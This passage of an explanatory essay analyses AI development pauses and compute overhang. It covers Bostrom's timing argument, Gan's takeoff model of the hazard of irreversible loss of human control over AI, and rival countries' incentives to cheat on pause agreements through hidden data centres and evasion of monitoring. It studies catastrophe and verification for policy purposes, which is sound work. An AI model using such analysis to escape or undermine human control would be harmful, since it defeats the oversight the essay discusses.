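| 50% | 2.3 years | 3.6 years |
| 90% | 1.2 years | 1.6 years |
| 99% | 9 months | 11 months |

Waiting longest makes sense when safety research is moderately effective, because waiting is pointless if the research achieves nothing and soon unnecessary if it achieves a great deal. In these figures, the downside of waiting is that people die in the meantime and later benefits count for less.

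In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit objected that existing people want more than long and pleasant lives for themselves, because they also want their children to be happy and the world to continue. Oliver Habryka objected to excluding future people at all. He argued that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's survival on a slim chance of immortality.

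Another commenter tested how much the assumption matters by rerunning Bostrom's basic model, which leaves out the later adjustments. With a 20% initial risk that falls by a tenth each year, the best launch date for people who care only about their own lifespan is 8 months away, and they can expect to live another 1,120 years. If they would give up a tenth of those years for future generations, they should wait 11 years. By Bostrom's formula, the extra wait cuts the risk at launch from about 19% to 6%.

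Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse the existing-people view as the whole of ethics, and wanted to work out what it implies as one plausible part. A defender added that most people care far more about their living relatives than about distant descendants, citing falling birth rates and surveys in which people asked directly don't regard extinction as uniquely bad. Habryka answered that caring less about future people is very different from not minding whether humanity dies out.

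Other readers questioned whether superintelligence and death at the usual age were the only options. Medicine might extend lives without superintelligence, or people might preserve their brains in the hope of later revival. Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would justify longer waits. He added that AI short of superintelligence might bring such progress, which gave him another reason to put any pause as late as possible.

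Haggstrom, a Swedish mathematician, reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58 and fears that AI might kill him before he is 65, so even the interests of people alive today can't settle whether to accelerate unless people agree about the risk. Bostrom denies that his analysis supports any particular policy.

Giving more weight to future people weakens the case for hurrying more than it weakens the case for a late pause. If a few years' delay matters little compared with humanity's whole future, there is less reason to rush to AGI. But if Bostrom is right about the safety windfall, a month spent with the finished system would still reduce the risk more than a month spent earlier.

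## Calculating the risk with and without a pause

Comparing early months of safety work with late ones leaves out the danger people face during those months. A pause extends the time people spend with existing models, and if developers then catch up quickly, people spend less time with each of the more dangerous models that follow. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) combines these effects with the benefits of safety research in one mathematical model. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, wanted to know whether a regulator can promise to limit both the monthly risk of catastrophe and the delay. His equations can also estimate how much of a pause's benefit an overhang would remove.

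### Speed and hazard

Gan models a single laboratory during the takeoff period, which starts when an AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when an AI outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Capability rises from 0 to 1 over this period. The laboratory divides its compute among capability research, safety research and serving customers. Its speed of progress is

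speed = research productivity × (compute used for capability research)^ε

The exponent ε determines how much research speeds up when compute increases. Gan sets it to one half, so the laboratory needs four times as much compute to double its research speed. Research productivity rises tenfold over the takeoff period because better models do research faster. Compute doubles every six months, so it grows eightfold in 18 months, which makes research about 2.8 times as fast. Together, the two effects make progress about 28 times as fast at the end as at the start. Without a pause, the laboratory takes about 15 months to cover the first half of the capability range and 3 months for the second.

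The catastrophe in the risk model is an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Its hazard is the monthly rate at which it occurs, given that it hasn't happened yet. This hazard has two sources. State hazard comes from living alongside a given AI model and accumulates for as long as that model is the most capable one. Step hazard comes from moving to a stronger, still unfamiliar model and depends on how much capability the laboratory gains.

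hazard per month = (state hazard + step hazard × speed) × e^(−S)

S stands for safety knowledge, such as methods for aligning and testing models. The factor e^(−S) starts at 1 and falls as knowledge accumulates. Each increase of about 0.69 in S halves the hazard. Gan assumes that knowledge gained on early models protects equally well against the risks of later ones.

At half the speed, the laboratory spends twice as long at each level and accumulates twice as much state hazard there. The monthly step hazard halves, but the laboratory faces it for twice as long, so the total doesn't change. During a pause, the laboratory accumulates state hazard but no step hazard.

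The cumulative hazard H is the sum of the monthly hazards, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). A hazard of 0.01 a month for a year gives an H of 0.12 and a probability of catastrophe of about 11%. A 75% probability corresponds to an H of about 1.386.

### Judgments used as inputs

The scenario's main numbers are judgments rather than estimates from data. Gan takes most of the targets from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of tentative proposals for American regulation. At full speed, the takeoff period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% probability of catastrophe. If the government capped each company's risk and outside assessors checked it, the probability would fall to about 40%. If the leading laboratory's progress stopped, a rival would need about a year to catch up.

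Gan then adds his own assumptions that state and step hazard each make up half the danger at full speed, and that three quarters of the danger comes in the upper half of the capability range. He also assumes that the laboratory spends 50% of its compute on capability research, 5% on safety research and 45% on customers.

He calculates the productivity of safety research from the fall in risk from 75% to 40%, treating the risk cap as equivalent to a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff period. During this imagined pause, the laboratory's compute stays constant, and afterwards it progresses exactly as it would have without the pause. To reduce risk to 40%, each month of safety research has to remove 8.3% of all later hazard, which multiplies later hazard by 0.356 over twelve months.

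So the figure of 0.356 comes from the AI Futures Project's judgment about a regulatory system and Gan's assumption that a year's pause would have the same effect. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe.

The 75% figure is also much higher than many other estimates. Gan cites a 2022 forecast of a 25% chance that AI will take over against human wishes by 2100, and surveys in which the median AI researcher gave 5% to 10%. These estimates cover different events and periods. A lower starting probability would reduce every hazard in the model by the same factor, so a pause would prevent fewer catastrophes but would still change cumulative hazard by the same proportion.

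### Catch-up after a 12-month pause

Compute quadruples in a year, so at a given level of capability the laboratory can do research twice as fast a year later. In suitable units, the laboratory has accumulated 2^(t/12) − 1 of research capacity by month t. Without a pause, the takeoff period ends in month 18, so takeoff requires 2^(18/12) − 1, or about 1.83 units.

If the laboratory pauses for the first 12 months, it does none of this research, but its compute keeps growing. It resumes when 2^(t/12) equals 2 and finishes when that value has risen by 1.83 to 3.83, at month 23.2. The research takes 11.2 months instead of 18, so the 12-month pause delays the end of the takeoff period by only 5.2 months.

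The formula also shows how longer pauses would compress what follows:

| Pause at the start | Takeoff period ends | Time needed after restart | Time in the upper half of the capability range |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | month 18 | 18 months | 2.9 months |
| 12 months | month 23.2 | 11.2 months | 2.1 months |
| 24 months | month 30.5 | 6.5 months | 1.4 months |
| 36 months | month 39.6 | 3.6 months | 0.8 months |

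Because of the overhang in Gan's model, after a three-year pause the laboratory would pass through the most dangerous half of the range in little more than three weeks. This result requires the laboratory's compute to grow 64-fold during the pause, whereas the world's AI hardware would grow roughly 16-fold in that time if recent trends continued.

### A pause that teaches researchers nothing

In Gan's scenario, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the probability of catastrophe by 4.72 percentage points, from 75% to about 70%, even if safety research achieves nothing and the pause therefore can't make any later model safer.

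The first model in the takeoff period has a state hazard of only 0.00235 a month, so keeping it for an extra year adds 0.0282 to the cumulative hazard. After restarting, the laboratory spends less time with each of the later, more dangerous models, which reduces state hazard by 0.201. Step hazard stays the same because the laboratory still takes the same steps, so the net fall in cumulative hazard is about 0.173.

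The benefit here comes entirely from the rapid catch-up that opponents of pausing fear. It depends on the assumption that step hazard is proportional to speed, and on the paused model being much safer than the later ones. If every model had the same state hazard, the pause would add risk, because the takeoff period would end 5.2 months later with the same danger each month.

The longer the laboratory waits before pausing, the more dangerous the model it keeps in use. A 12-month pause therefore lowers the risk if it starts before about month 12.8 and raises it if it starts later. One that starts in month 15 adds 7.7 percentage points to the risk.

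Slowing down throughout the takeoff period is also harmful when safety research achieves nothing. Gan considers a rule that cuts the share of compute used for capability research from 50% to 7.7%, so the takeoff period ends in month 30. This rule raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 points because the laboratory spends longer at every level, including the most dangerous ones. Requiring the laboratory to do its research with models from 21 months earlier adds 16.8 points because this slows progress most near the end.

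The 4.72-point benefit of an early pause depends on how dangerous the AI models are assumed to be. In this calculation, Gan removes all safety knowledge but lowers the models' hazards so that full speed still carries a 75% risk. If he removes the knowledge and keeps the original hazards, catastrophe is 99.6% likely at full speed, and the early pause lowers that by less than half a point. When he doubles the takeoff period to 36 months and refits the model, the benefit is 2.3 points.

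### When faster progress is more dangerous

The calculation accounts for the overhang worry in its assumption about step hazard. A team that makes two months' progress in one may have less time to test each change, and people outside the laboratory may have less time to notice problems. Gan acknowledges that if hazard grows more than proportionally with speed, catching up after a pause could add risk.

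A simple extension shows how much depends on this. Let v be the speed of progress, h the state hazard and k the step hazard, and suppose step hazard per month grows as v^p. Crossing one unit of capability takes 1/v months, so the total hazard for that unit is

(h + k·v^p) × 1/v = h/v + k·v^(p−1)

Gan's model uses p = 1. The second term is then k, so faster progress reduces state hazard and leaves step hazard unchanged. If p = 2, the second term is k·v, so doubling the speed doubles step hazard.

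The following table takes h as 0.04 and k as 0.01, numbers invented for illustration:

| Speed | Total hazard, p = 1 | Total hazard, p = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 2 | 0.030 | 0.040 |
| 4 | 0.020 | 0.050 |
| 8 | 0.015 | 0.085 |

With p = 2, increasing the speed from 1 to 2 makes the crossing safer, but increasing it from 1 to 8 makes it more dangerous. Speeding up raises the total risk when the old speed times the new speed exceeds h/k, which is 4 here. The safest speed is the square root of h/k, or 2. So while existing models are dangerous, the slowest possible progress isn't the safest, even if faster steps are riskier.

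Gan doesn't calculate this case for his scenario, but his equations can be adapted to it. Suppose p = 2 and the path without a pause is exactly as dangerous as before. After a 12-month pause, the laboratory crosses each level between 1.35 and 2 times as fast as it would have without one. The extra speed adds about 0.287 to the step hazard, more than the 0.201 it takes off the state hazard. If safety research achieves nothing, the pause raises the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 78%, whereas with p = 1 the pause lowered it to 70%.

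### Trammell and Aschenbrenner on growth and survival

Gan bases his accounting partly on a more general model of technology and human extinction from *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024). In that paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner ask whether faster technological progress makes humanity more likely to survive in the long run. They first assume that risk depends only on the current level of technology. If humanity stays forever at a level that carries any risk, catastrophe eventually becomes certain. Moving faster through the same levels shortens the exposure, which improves the odds of survival unless catastrophe is certain anyway.

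They then assume that the hazard grows as a power of the speed of progress, with an exponent that plays the same role as p. Without any policy response, faster progress lowers cumulative risk if the exponent is below 1, leaves it unchanged if the exponent is 1, and raises it if the exponent is above 1.

A policy response can move this threshold. In their model, people become more willing to give up consumption for safety as they grow richer, because extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more. A government that balances the two well also takes stronger precautions when faster progress raises the immediate danger. Once such precautions are under way, a brief acceleration lowers risk as long as the exponent is below

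1 + β/(γ − 1)

Here β measures how strongly the hazard falls when people give up consumption, and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With γ = 2, at the upper end of what they regard as standard estimates, the threshold is 1 + β. They assume β is greater than 1, so the threshold is above 2, and faster progress would be safer even when p = 2.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that this version of the model understates the cost of precautions when several risky projects run at once. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases can protect against many biological experiments for the same cost, but every laboratory needs its own safety equipment. They also assume that governments choose the best policy, and say that a bad enough policy failure could reverse the result. One possible example is AI companies rushing to use accumulated chips after a pause, under rules written for slower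 progress.

In the newer version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the safest growth rate is typically positive and may easily be high. 2PM's business newsletter article *Strategy* (2026) uses this version to argue against technological pauses in general. But it also quotes a passage where Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that faster growth raises the risk of the transition if hazard rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation. In that case, the safest growth rate is finite, though still above zero as long as existing technology carries any risk.

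These results apply less directly to a temporary AI pause than 2PM suggests. In them, catastrophe is certain when technology stops forever at a dangerous level. A temporary stop adds the current hazard multiplied by the length of the pause, which is only 0.0282 for a one-year pause in Gan's example. The 2024 paper also considers speeding up or slowing down all technology together, including the technologies that make people safer, whereas vaccines and disease monitoring could keep improving during an AI pause.

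Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample that fits the case for pausing. In it, technology becomes more dangerous as it advances, while protective policies and tools improve steadily with time, whatever the speed of technology. Faster progress therefore brings the danger sooner without speeding up the protection, which in this example reduces the chance of long-term survival to zero. Safety research in Gan's model is similar, because it produces the same amount of knowledge each month however capable the models are.

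### How much catch-up would cancel a year of safety research

If safety research is as productive as Gan estimates by fitting his model to his targets, a year of it multiplies later hazard by 0.356. A rapid catch-up would then have to multiply the remaining hazard by about 2.8 (1/0.356) to cancel the benefit. If safety research were half as productive, a year of it would multiply later hazard by 0.597, and the break-even multiple would be about 1.7. Waiting also adds some hazard, which lowers these multiples, but only slightly for a pause at the start.

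Catch-up can raise the remaining hazard even if p = 1, because it leaves less time for safety research while the laboratory develops new models. After a 12-month pause, the takeoff period ends only 5.2 months late, so researchers reach the final model with 5.2 extra months of knowledge instead of the 12 they would have had if the laboratory had resumed its old pace. The 5.2 months multiply the final model's hazard by about 0.64, whereas 12 months would have multiplied it by 0.356.

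The next table applies Gan's equations to a 12-month pause at the start, with safety research receiving its usual 5% of compute throughout. Without the pause, the probability of catastrophe is 75% in every row. Gan reports the 40% result and the fall to 70%. The other figures follow from his equations, and those in the last column also use the extension to p = 2.

| Productivity of safety research | Old pace after the pause | Fast catch-up, p = 1 | Fast catch-up, p = 2 |
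|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 70% | 78% |
| Half the fitted value | 57% | 61% | 69% |
| Fitted value | 40% | 52% | 59% |

At the productivity Gan fitted for safety research, catch-up removes about a third of the pause's benefit if p = 1 and more than half if p = 2. It multiplies the remaining hazard by about 1.4 if p = 1 and 1.8 if p = 2, but would have to multiply it by 2.8 to cancel the benefit. At that productivity, this pause would do net harm only if step hazard grew faster than the cube of speed. If p = 2, the pause lowers the risk as long as safety research is at least about 15% as productive as Gan's fit.

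In this scenario, the overhang makes an early one-year pause less useful but not harmful, unless safety research achieves very little or danger rises extremely steeply with speed. Someone who thinks researchers can learn almost nothing from early models would use the table's top row and could conclude that the pause is harmful.

The risk also depends on how the laboratory uses its compute during the pause. If it moves its capability-research compute into safety research, knowledge grows 2.16 times as fast as usual, with diminishing returns to extra compute limiting the speedup. A year of this multiplies later hazard by about 0.11, so catch-up would have to multiply the remaining hazard by more than nine to cancel the reduction. Gan finds that a year-long pause of this kind leaves a 15% probability of catastrophe if the laboratory then resumes its old pace, and 20% if it starts slightly later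 and uses its full research share afterwards.

### Using the spare compute for safety

The laboratory doesn't have to use its extra compute to progress faster. After a 12-month pause it has four times as much compute as before, so it can follow the original path exactly one year late with one eighth of its compute instead of one half. It can use the rest for safety research or for customers.

Under the policy Gan calls "learn-then-replay", the laboratory devotes all its compute to safety research for a year and then develops new models at the old pace. If it also puts all its spare compute into safety research during development, the probability of catastrophe falls to 2% at the fitted productivity of safety research. If safety research is only 69% as productive as that, the probability is 8%. Below that level of productivity, the policy no longer keeps the monthly hazard within Gan's limit.

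Customers receive no AI services during the 30-month pause, so they lose 13% of the value they would otherwise have received over five years. A 7.5-month pause that shares the spare compute between customers and safety research reduces that loss to 4.1% and leaves an 8% probability of catastrophe at the fitted productivity. Both versions require someone to hold the laboratory to its old pace after the pause ends, even though it would have enough compute to go much faster.

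Gan also tests whether a later pause would be better, as Bostrom argues. If the productivity of safety research stays constant and its findings remain useful, a pause at the start lowers the risk most. The best time to start the pause moves to month 9.2 if safety research becomes three times as productive over the takeoff period and half of early knowledge stops being useful by the end of that period. The later pause then leaves a 27% probability of catastrophe, compared with 30% for a pause at the start. If safety research becomes more productive but early knowledge stays useful, pausing at the start is still best.

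### Limits of the model

Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months regardless of regulation. If companies bought fewer chips during a pause, as they probably would, catch-up would be slower. If the laboratory's compute stopped growing during the pause, the laboratory would resume at its old pace, and the results would match the first column of percentages in the table above. At the fitted productivity of safety research, this would make the pause more useful, because researchers would keep the full 12 months of extra learning. If safety research achieved nothing, stopping compute growth would remove the early pause's only benefit.

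The model also treats progress as continuous, with speed limited by the square root of compute. This rules out sudden leaps, such as a large training run that skips several levels of capability. The p = 2 case captures some of this danger, but not the possibility that researchers never see an AI of intermediate capability. If AI has a threshold beyond which it quickly becomes much more capable, the model's smooth path is a poor guide to what happens after a pause.

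Gan considers only pauses that begin after AI has automated software engineering. A pause today would come earlier, when models are less dangerous but researchers may also learn less from them about superhuman systems. He also assumes that researchers learn as much in the twelfth month of a pause as in the first, which becomes less plausible the longer the pause lasts. If half of what researchers learned early became useless by the end of the takeoff period, a year-long pause at the start with extra safety research would lower the probability of catastrophe by 44 percentage points instead of 60.

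In his calculation, the laboratory always obeys the rules, and its rival appears only as a 12-month limit on delay. He leaves agreements between countries to a companion paper. The main scenario counts hazard only until the end of the takeoff period because he assumes that an AI still under human control by then could help keep its successors safe. If that assumption is wrong, the danger continues after the calculation stops, and safety knowledge gained during a pause would have more hazard to reduce.

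## Rivals, secret development and the time left to respond

Growing compute matters during a pause as well as after it. If two countries freeze their best models at today's level for two years, each will own more chips at the end than at the start. A government that secretly breaks the agreement at that point needs less time to pass the frozen level than if it had cheated on the first day. A rival that never agreed to stop can use its own growing supply of chips throughout the pause.

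### Whose capacity accumulates

Suppose one company stops training larger models for six months while its competitors continue. Its new chips serve customers and would allow a bigger training run later, so it has an overhang. Thanks to the competitors, the world's best model still improves at about the usual rate. When the company resumes and uses its extra chips, it catches up with models that already exist. This causes no jump in the best model's capabilities, so the main concern is that the company has lost its lead.

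Rodriguez estimates that pausing for a month today would put competitors about a month ahead, and expects the gap to be larger once AI does all the research. She also points out that OpenAI's 2025 safety framework lets the company relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without them. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the labs' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by continuing, whatever the others do, but all would be better off if everyone stopped.

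If the United States paused and China didn't, both problems would arise. Democracies have a substantial lead in compute, according to Anthropic, so American companies would hold a great deal of capacity that they couldn't use for larger runs, which would be a true overhang. Chinese developers would have no overhang, because they could keep using their chips for training, but they would narrow the American lead.

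Rivals might also slow down. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* observes that most advances in one country quickly spread to the other, or the other steals them. The AI Futures Project therefore expects a slowdown in the United States to slow China as well. Chinese companies would have worse algorithms to steal and weaker American models for distillation, which is training one model on another's outputs.

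When rival countries pause AI development together, each still accumulates computing capacity. Each could use that capacity to make a sudden advance after the pause or a secret one during it.

| Who pauses | Who builds up an overhang | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| One company | That company | Competitors take its lead |
| One country | Companies in that country | Foreign developers catch up, and a jump may follow at home |
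| Rivals together | All of them | Secret development during the pause, and a jump afterwards |

### How long a halted leader stays ahead

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, extends his single-laboratory model to two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and by learning from the leader, and this learning closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month:

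follower's speed = own research + share closed by learning × gap

In a simplified version, the leader stops and the follower's own research never speeds up. Suppose the gap is 100 points, the follower's research adds 3.4 points a month, and learning from the leader closes 13.2% of the remaining gap each month. The follower gains 16.6 points a month at first, and at that pace it is six months behind. But learning adds only 6.6 points a month once half the gap is closed, and almost nothing by the end. The first 50 points take 3.8 months and the last 50 take 8.2, so the follower needs 12 months to make up a six-month lead.

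Gan takes several judgments from the AI Futures Project, including the lead and the catch-up time. He then calculates how much the follower would have to learn from the leader for both to be true. In his full model, this learning accounts for 81% of the follower's initial progress, but nobody has measured the real share.

On these assumptions, the leader can pause alone for 12 months before the follower overtakes it. If it spends the pause on safety research, the probability of a global catastrophe falls from 80% to 29%. These figures assume that whichever country completes the takeoff period first also ends the danger from the other, for example by stopping its programme. If the follower's models remain dangerous until it completes its own takeoff period, the leader's pause lowers the probability only from 99% to 94%.

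Better security would give the leader more time. The follower would take 14.9 months to catch up if it learned from the leader at half the rate, and 13.5 months if its own research were a quarter slower.

Some national rules could make the world less safe even if they reduce risk at home. Gan considers a cap on the leader's monthly risk. It lowers the danger from the leader's own models from 75% to 65% when he ignores the follower, but raises the global probability of catastrophe from 80% to 97% when the follower is racing. The cap slows the leader most when models are most dangerous, which gives an unregulated follower time to catch up at that stage.

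### A shrinking response window

If both countries pause, the gap between their models stays the same. But the follower's compute keeps growing as in the single-laboratory model, so it can do research twice as fast after a year and four times as fast after two. A follower that starts a secret programme on the first day needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. If it starts after 12 months of compliance, it needs 8.61 months, and after 24 months of compliance it needs 5.74. Extra chips don't help the follower learn from the leader faster, so after two years the time needed has fallen by about half, even though the follower can do research four times as fast.

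The response window is the time the leader has to discover the follower's secret programme and restart its own before the follower overtakes it. Under an agreement, inspectors might promise to detect cheating within ten months. That would be soon enough if the follower began cheating at the start of the pause, but could be too late if it began a year later.

Gan then asks whether both governments would keep the agreement voluntarily. He gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both comply, 1.0 if both race, 3.2 if it cheats and the other doesn't respond, and 0.6 if it waits while the other advances. Without monitoring, each would do better by cheating. If inspectors discover the cheating in time, the other country restarts and the cheater gets only 1.0. If the chance of such a discovery is p, the average payoff from cheating is 3.2 − 2.2p, which falls to the 2.5 from complying when p reaches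 0.7/2.2, or about 32%.

Halving the response window means inspectors must do twice as much monitoring to keep that 32% chance, and Gan assumes that the cost rises in proportion. Neither country will pay more for monitoring than it gains from cooperating instead of racing, which is 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5.

| Month in which cheating starts | Response window | Average time in which monitoring must find a secret programme | Cost to each country |
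|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 31 months | 0.86 |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 22 months | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 19 months | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 15 months | 1.80 |

In this example, cooperation can last through month 18.9, when the window has shrunk to 6.89 months and the cost reaches 1.5. If the countries also agree to do equal amounts of safety research and inspectors verify it, cooperation becomes safer, its payoff rises from 2.5 to 2.6, and it can last through month 25.5.

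If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation can last through month 31.8. Gan's calculation stops there because the planned pause lasts 36 months, and a follower that started cheating later would not catch up before the pause ended. If monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement can't begin. A leader that needs two months to restart its programme can rely on cooperation only through month 10.9.

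### What the dates depend on

The window shrinks because compute grows, but the dates depend on numbers that Gan chose. He calculates the payoffs from the values he assigns to survival and strategic control, and he says no evidence guides those values. The monitoring cost is also illustrative. If compute doubled every three months instead of every six, cooperation would last only through month 10.9. With slower growth, closer to the recent trend, it would last longer.

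Gan also assumes that a cheating leader would always need 12 months to gain a decisive advantage. If growing compute shortened that time as well, cooperation might last only through month 12.4.

Similar rivals have even less time to respond. A follower that is six months behind, has as much compute as the leader and learns nothing from the leader catches up in 4.4 months. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example, so the agreement can't start at the original cost of monitoring, but it could at half that cost.

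The amount of monitoring that makes cheating unattractive would not prevent it, and a government that cheated anyway would escape timely discovery 68% of the time. Reducing that to 10% at the start of the pause would take six times as much monitoring, by Gan's formula, and would cost more than three times what either country is willing to pay.

The threat to restart may not be believable either. The payoffs assume a 40% chance of catastrophe if both countries race, but the takeoff scenario implies 80%. At 80%, a leader that discovered cheating would rather keep waiting than join a race, so the threat would not deter the follower from cheating. Safety research during the pause makes a race less dangerous, and the threat becomes believable after 6.1 months. Cooperation is then possible only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

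In Gan's scenario, even if the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits out all 36 months, the leader still finishes the takeoff period first, because it restarts with three years of accumulated chips and goes much faster than the follower. The overhang therefore protects the country that kept its word. Gan's example also treats being overtaken as a serious loss in itself, but the shrinking window is a serious problem only if a temporary lead is enough to do lasting harm, for instance if the follower could use its better models in a war before the leader recovered.

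### Better algorithms and a fixed compute limit

Many proposed agreements rely on a fixed limit on training compute. Rodriguez compares this to limiting a car's fuel while engineers keep improving the engine. With good enough algorithms, developers could build a forbidden model without breaking the limit.

Suppose governments set the limit at a tenth of the computation that a dangerous model requires. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, this margin lasts a little over two years. If they improve by 9% a year, the rate that Gundlach and colleagues' results imply for improvements that don't depend on scale, the margin lasts almost 27 years. How long a fixed limit works therefore depends greatly on how much a pause slows research into better methods.

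Restricting a rival's chips may not slow that research. Barnett, whose survey found that many improvements needed little compute, thinks American export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival states. Developers can also make models more capable in ways that a limit on training barely affects. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) discusses letting a finished model work longer on each problem, distilling a stronger model, and fine-tuning, which trains an existing model a little further and typically takes less than 1% of the computation of the original training.

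Governments can lower the limit as algorithms improve, but they then have to find and monitor smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, examined how easily inspectors could find data centres of different sizes. The table combines their findings with a threefold yearly improvement in algorithms, starting from a dangerous model that requires 10,000 H100 chips:

| Years of progress | Chips needed | How such a site looks from outside |
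|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | Has cooling towers or large chillers that are unusual for a building its size |
| 2 | About 1,100 | Has air-cooled chillers like those of a hospital or supermarket |
| 4 | About 120 | Fits into roughly one 12-metre container, with ordinary air conditioning |

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors can still find most sites with 10,000 chips, mainly by satellite, unless the owner hides them. Below that size, detection quickly becomes much harder. Their estimate relies on a single test, in which a computer program recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in satellite images and missed the four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better. Koopmanschap and Barten think a deliberately hidden site could escape notice even with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

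A cheating government could also split a training run between several small sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) warns that, as methods for splitting training improve, inspectors may have to check even data centres with only a few hundred chips. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or asking internet providers to look for unusual data traffic, though he thinks a skilled adversary might disguise the traffic.

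### Counting chips and revising the limit

Hidden sites need chips, which few companies can make. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures almost all advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory that AI chips require, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. Governments could track every new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre. Tracking would work about as well under a low compute limit as under a high one, because inspectors would follow individual chips instead of searching for large buildings.

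Chips that companies have already sold are harder to account for. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think they could trace many of the rest, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. A hidden cluster could contain up to that many chips, and training a frontier model may take only 10,000 to 100,000, according to Barnett. But one government is unlikely to secretly own all the missing chips.

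Tracking new chips would also slow a secret programme. Gan assumes that such a programme can draw on growing compute, but if every new chip went to a monitored site, a cheater would have only the chips it had hidden before the agreement. Using monitored chips would make discovery more likely. An agreement to stop producing new AI chips would have a similar effect and also keep the overhang small. In either case, better algorithms could still shorten the time a secret programme needs.

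Some detection methods don't depend much on the size of a site. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) suggests that whistleblowers and records of who has held each chip could reveal cheating even if a government spread its training over fairly small clusters. Gan proposes requiring faster detection as the pause goes on, or ending the pause earlier. Governments could write such changes and a schedule for lowering the compute limit into the agreement at the start, so they wouldn't have to negotiate each one later.

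Even a lower limit eventually fails if algorithms keep improving. Barnett therefore expects any pause longer than a few months to also need restrictions on research that makes AI more capable in general. Inspectors could regularly interview leading researchers about their work. Few people can advance the most capable models, so a government would find it hard to recruit them for a secret programme without anyone noticing. Monitoring researchers would stop working once AI systems could do the research themselves.

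For the same reason, Barnett wants governments to act before anyone builds such a system. A finished model can run on only a few chips, so inspectors would have to watch even small clusters. A government also could not prove that it had deleted a dangerous model, because the files are easy to copy. The late pause Bostrom prefers would therefore be harder to verify than an early one.

### Why rivals might agree

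A rival that cheats also exposes itself to the danger. In Gan's example, each country gains 1.5 by cooperating instead of racing: 0.9 from a lower risk of catastrophe and 0.6 from saved development costs. So a purely self-interested government could still agree to a pause and help pay for inspections.

In his takeoff scenario, a 24-month pause by both countries lowers the probability of catastrophe from 80% to 7% if the first country to finish ends the danger from the other. If it doesn't, the pause lowers the probability only from 99% to 79%, because the follower does less safety research and still has to go through its own takeoff. The leader therefore has good reason to help the follower with safety, even while guarding its other secrets.

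How much a government would pay for monitoring depends on how likely it thinks a catastrophe is. When Gan lowers the assumed probability of catastrophe under full-speed development from 75% to 25%, the threat to restart development becomes credible from the first day, but avoiding a race is worth much less. Cooperation then lasts only through month 0.1, or through month 5.3 if monitoring costs half as much.

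Inspections also reveal military secrets, a drawback Gan leaves out. Barnett doubts that world leaders would accept them today, but points out that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to intrusive inspections of nuclear sites under the START treaties despite their deep distrust. Both governments already considered the weapons being inspected a threat to their survival.

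## Testing concrete pause proposals

How strongly the overhang argument applies to a proposal depends on the answers to five questions:

1. What does the rule freeze, and what keeps growing?
2. How does the restriction end?
3. What safety work do people do in the meantime?
4. Who is outside the restriction?
5. How much time does it buy, and at what stage of development?

The size of the possible jump after a pause depends on what can keep growing during it, and how the pause ends determines whether developers can make that jump at once. The benefits to weigh against the jump are safety work and extra time. If developers not covered by the pause keep training larger models, the pause gains less time and the jump that follows is smaller.

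### One more month, one more clause

Governments considering a pause usually choose its length and its clauses, so the useful quantity is the marginal externality, the extra risk that one more month or one more clause imposes on everyone else. Economists call an effect external when it falls on people who had no part in the decision, as factory smoke falls on the neighbours. If the marginal externality is negative, the extra month or clause makes everyone else safer.

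Suppose the first six months of a halt to large training runs lower the chance of catastrophe by three percentage points, because companies fix their security. The next six months raise it by one point, because chips pile up and the fixes are already finished. In this invented example, a twelve-month halt lowers the risk by two points, but a six-month halt lowers it by three. Asking only whether a pause helps can therefore mislead, because it leaves out how long the pause should last.

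In Gan's takeoff model, described earlier, each month added to a pause at the start of the takeoff period delays the end of that period by more than the month before it. The first month causes only 0.36 months of delay, because the laboratory recovers the rest with the chips it has added. The 13th month adds 0.53 months of delay, the 25th adds 0.69 and the 37th adds 0.82. After a long pause, the remaining development takes so little time that more chips can barely shorten it, so each further month of pause comes closer to adding a full month of delay.

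A pause's terms can matter more than its length, so proposals that people would all call a three-year pause can have different effects. A three-year cap on training compute allows a roughly 16-fold jump in training compute when it ends, if chip purchases grow as usual. Adding a clause that stops the stock of chips from growing eliminates the jump. Adding a ban on experiments with existing large models instead would reduce safety work without making the jump any smaller.

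### The six-month halt of 2023

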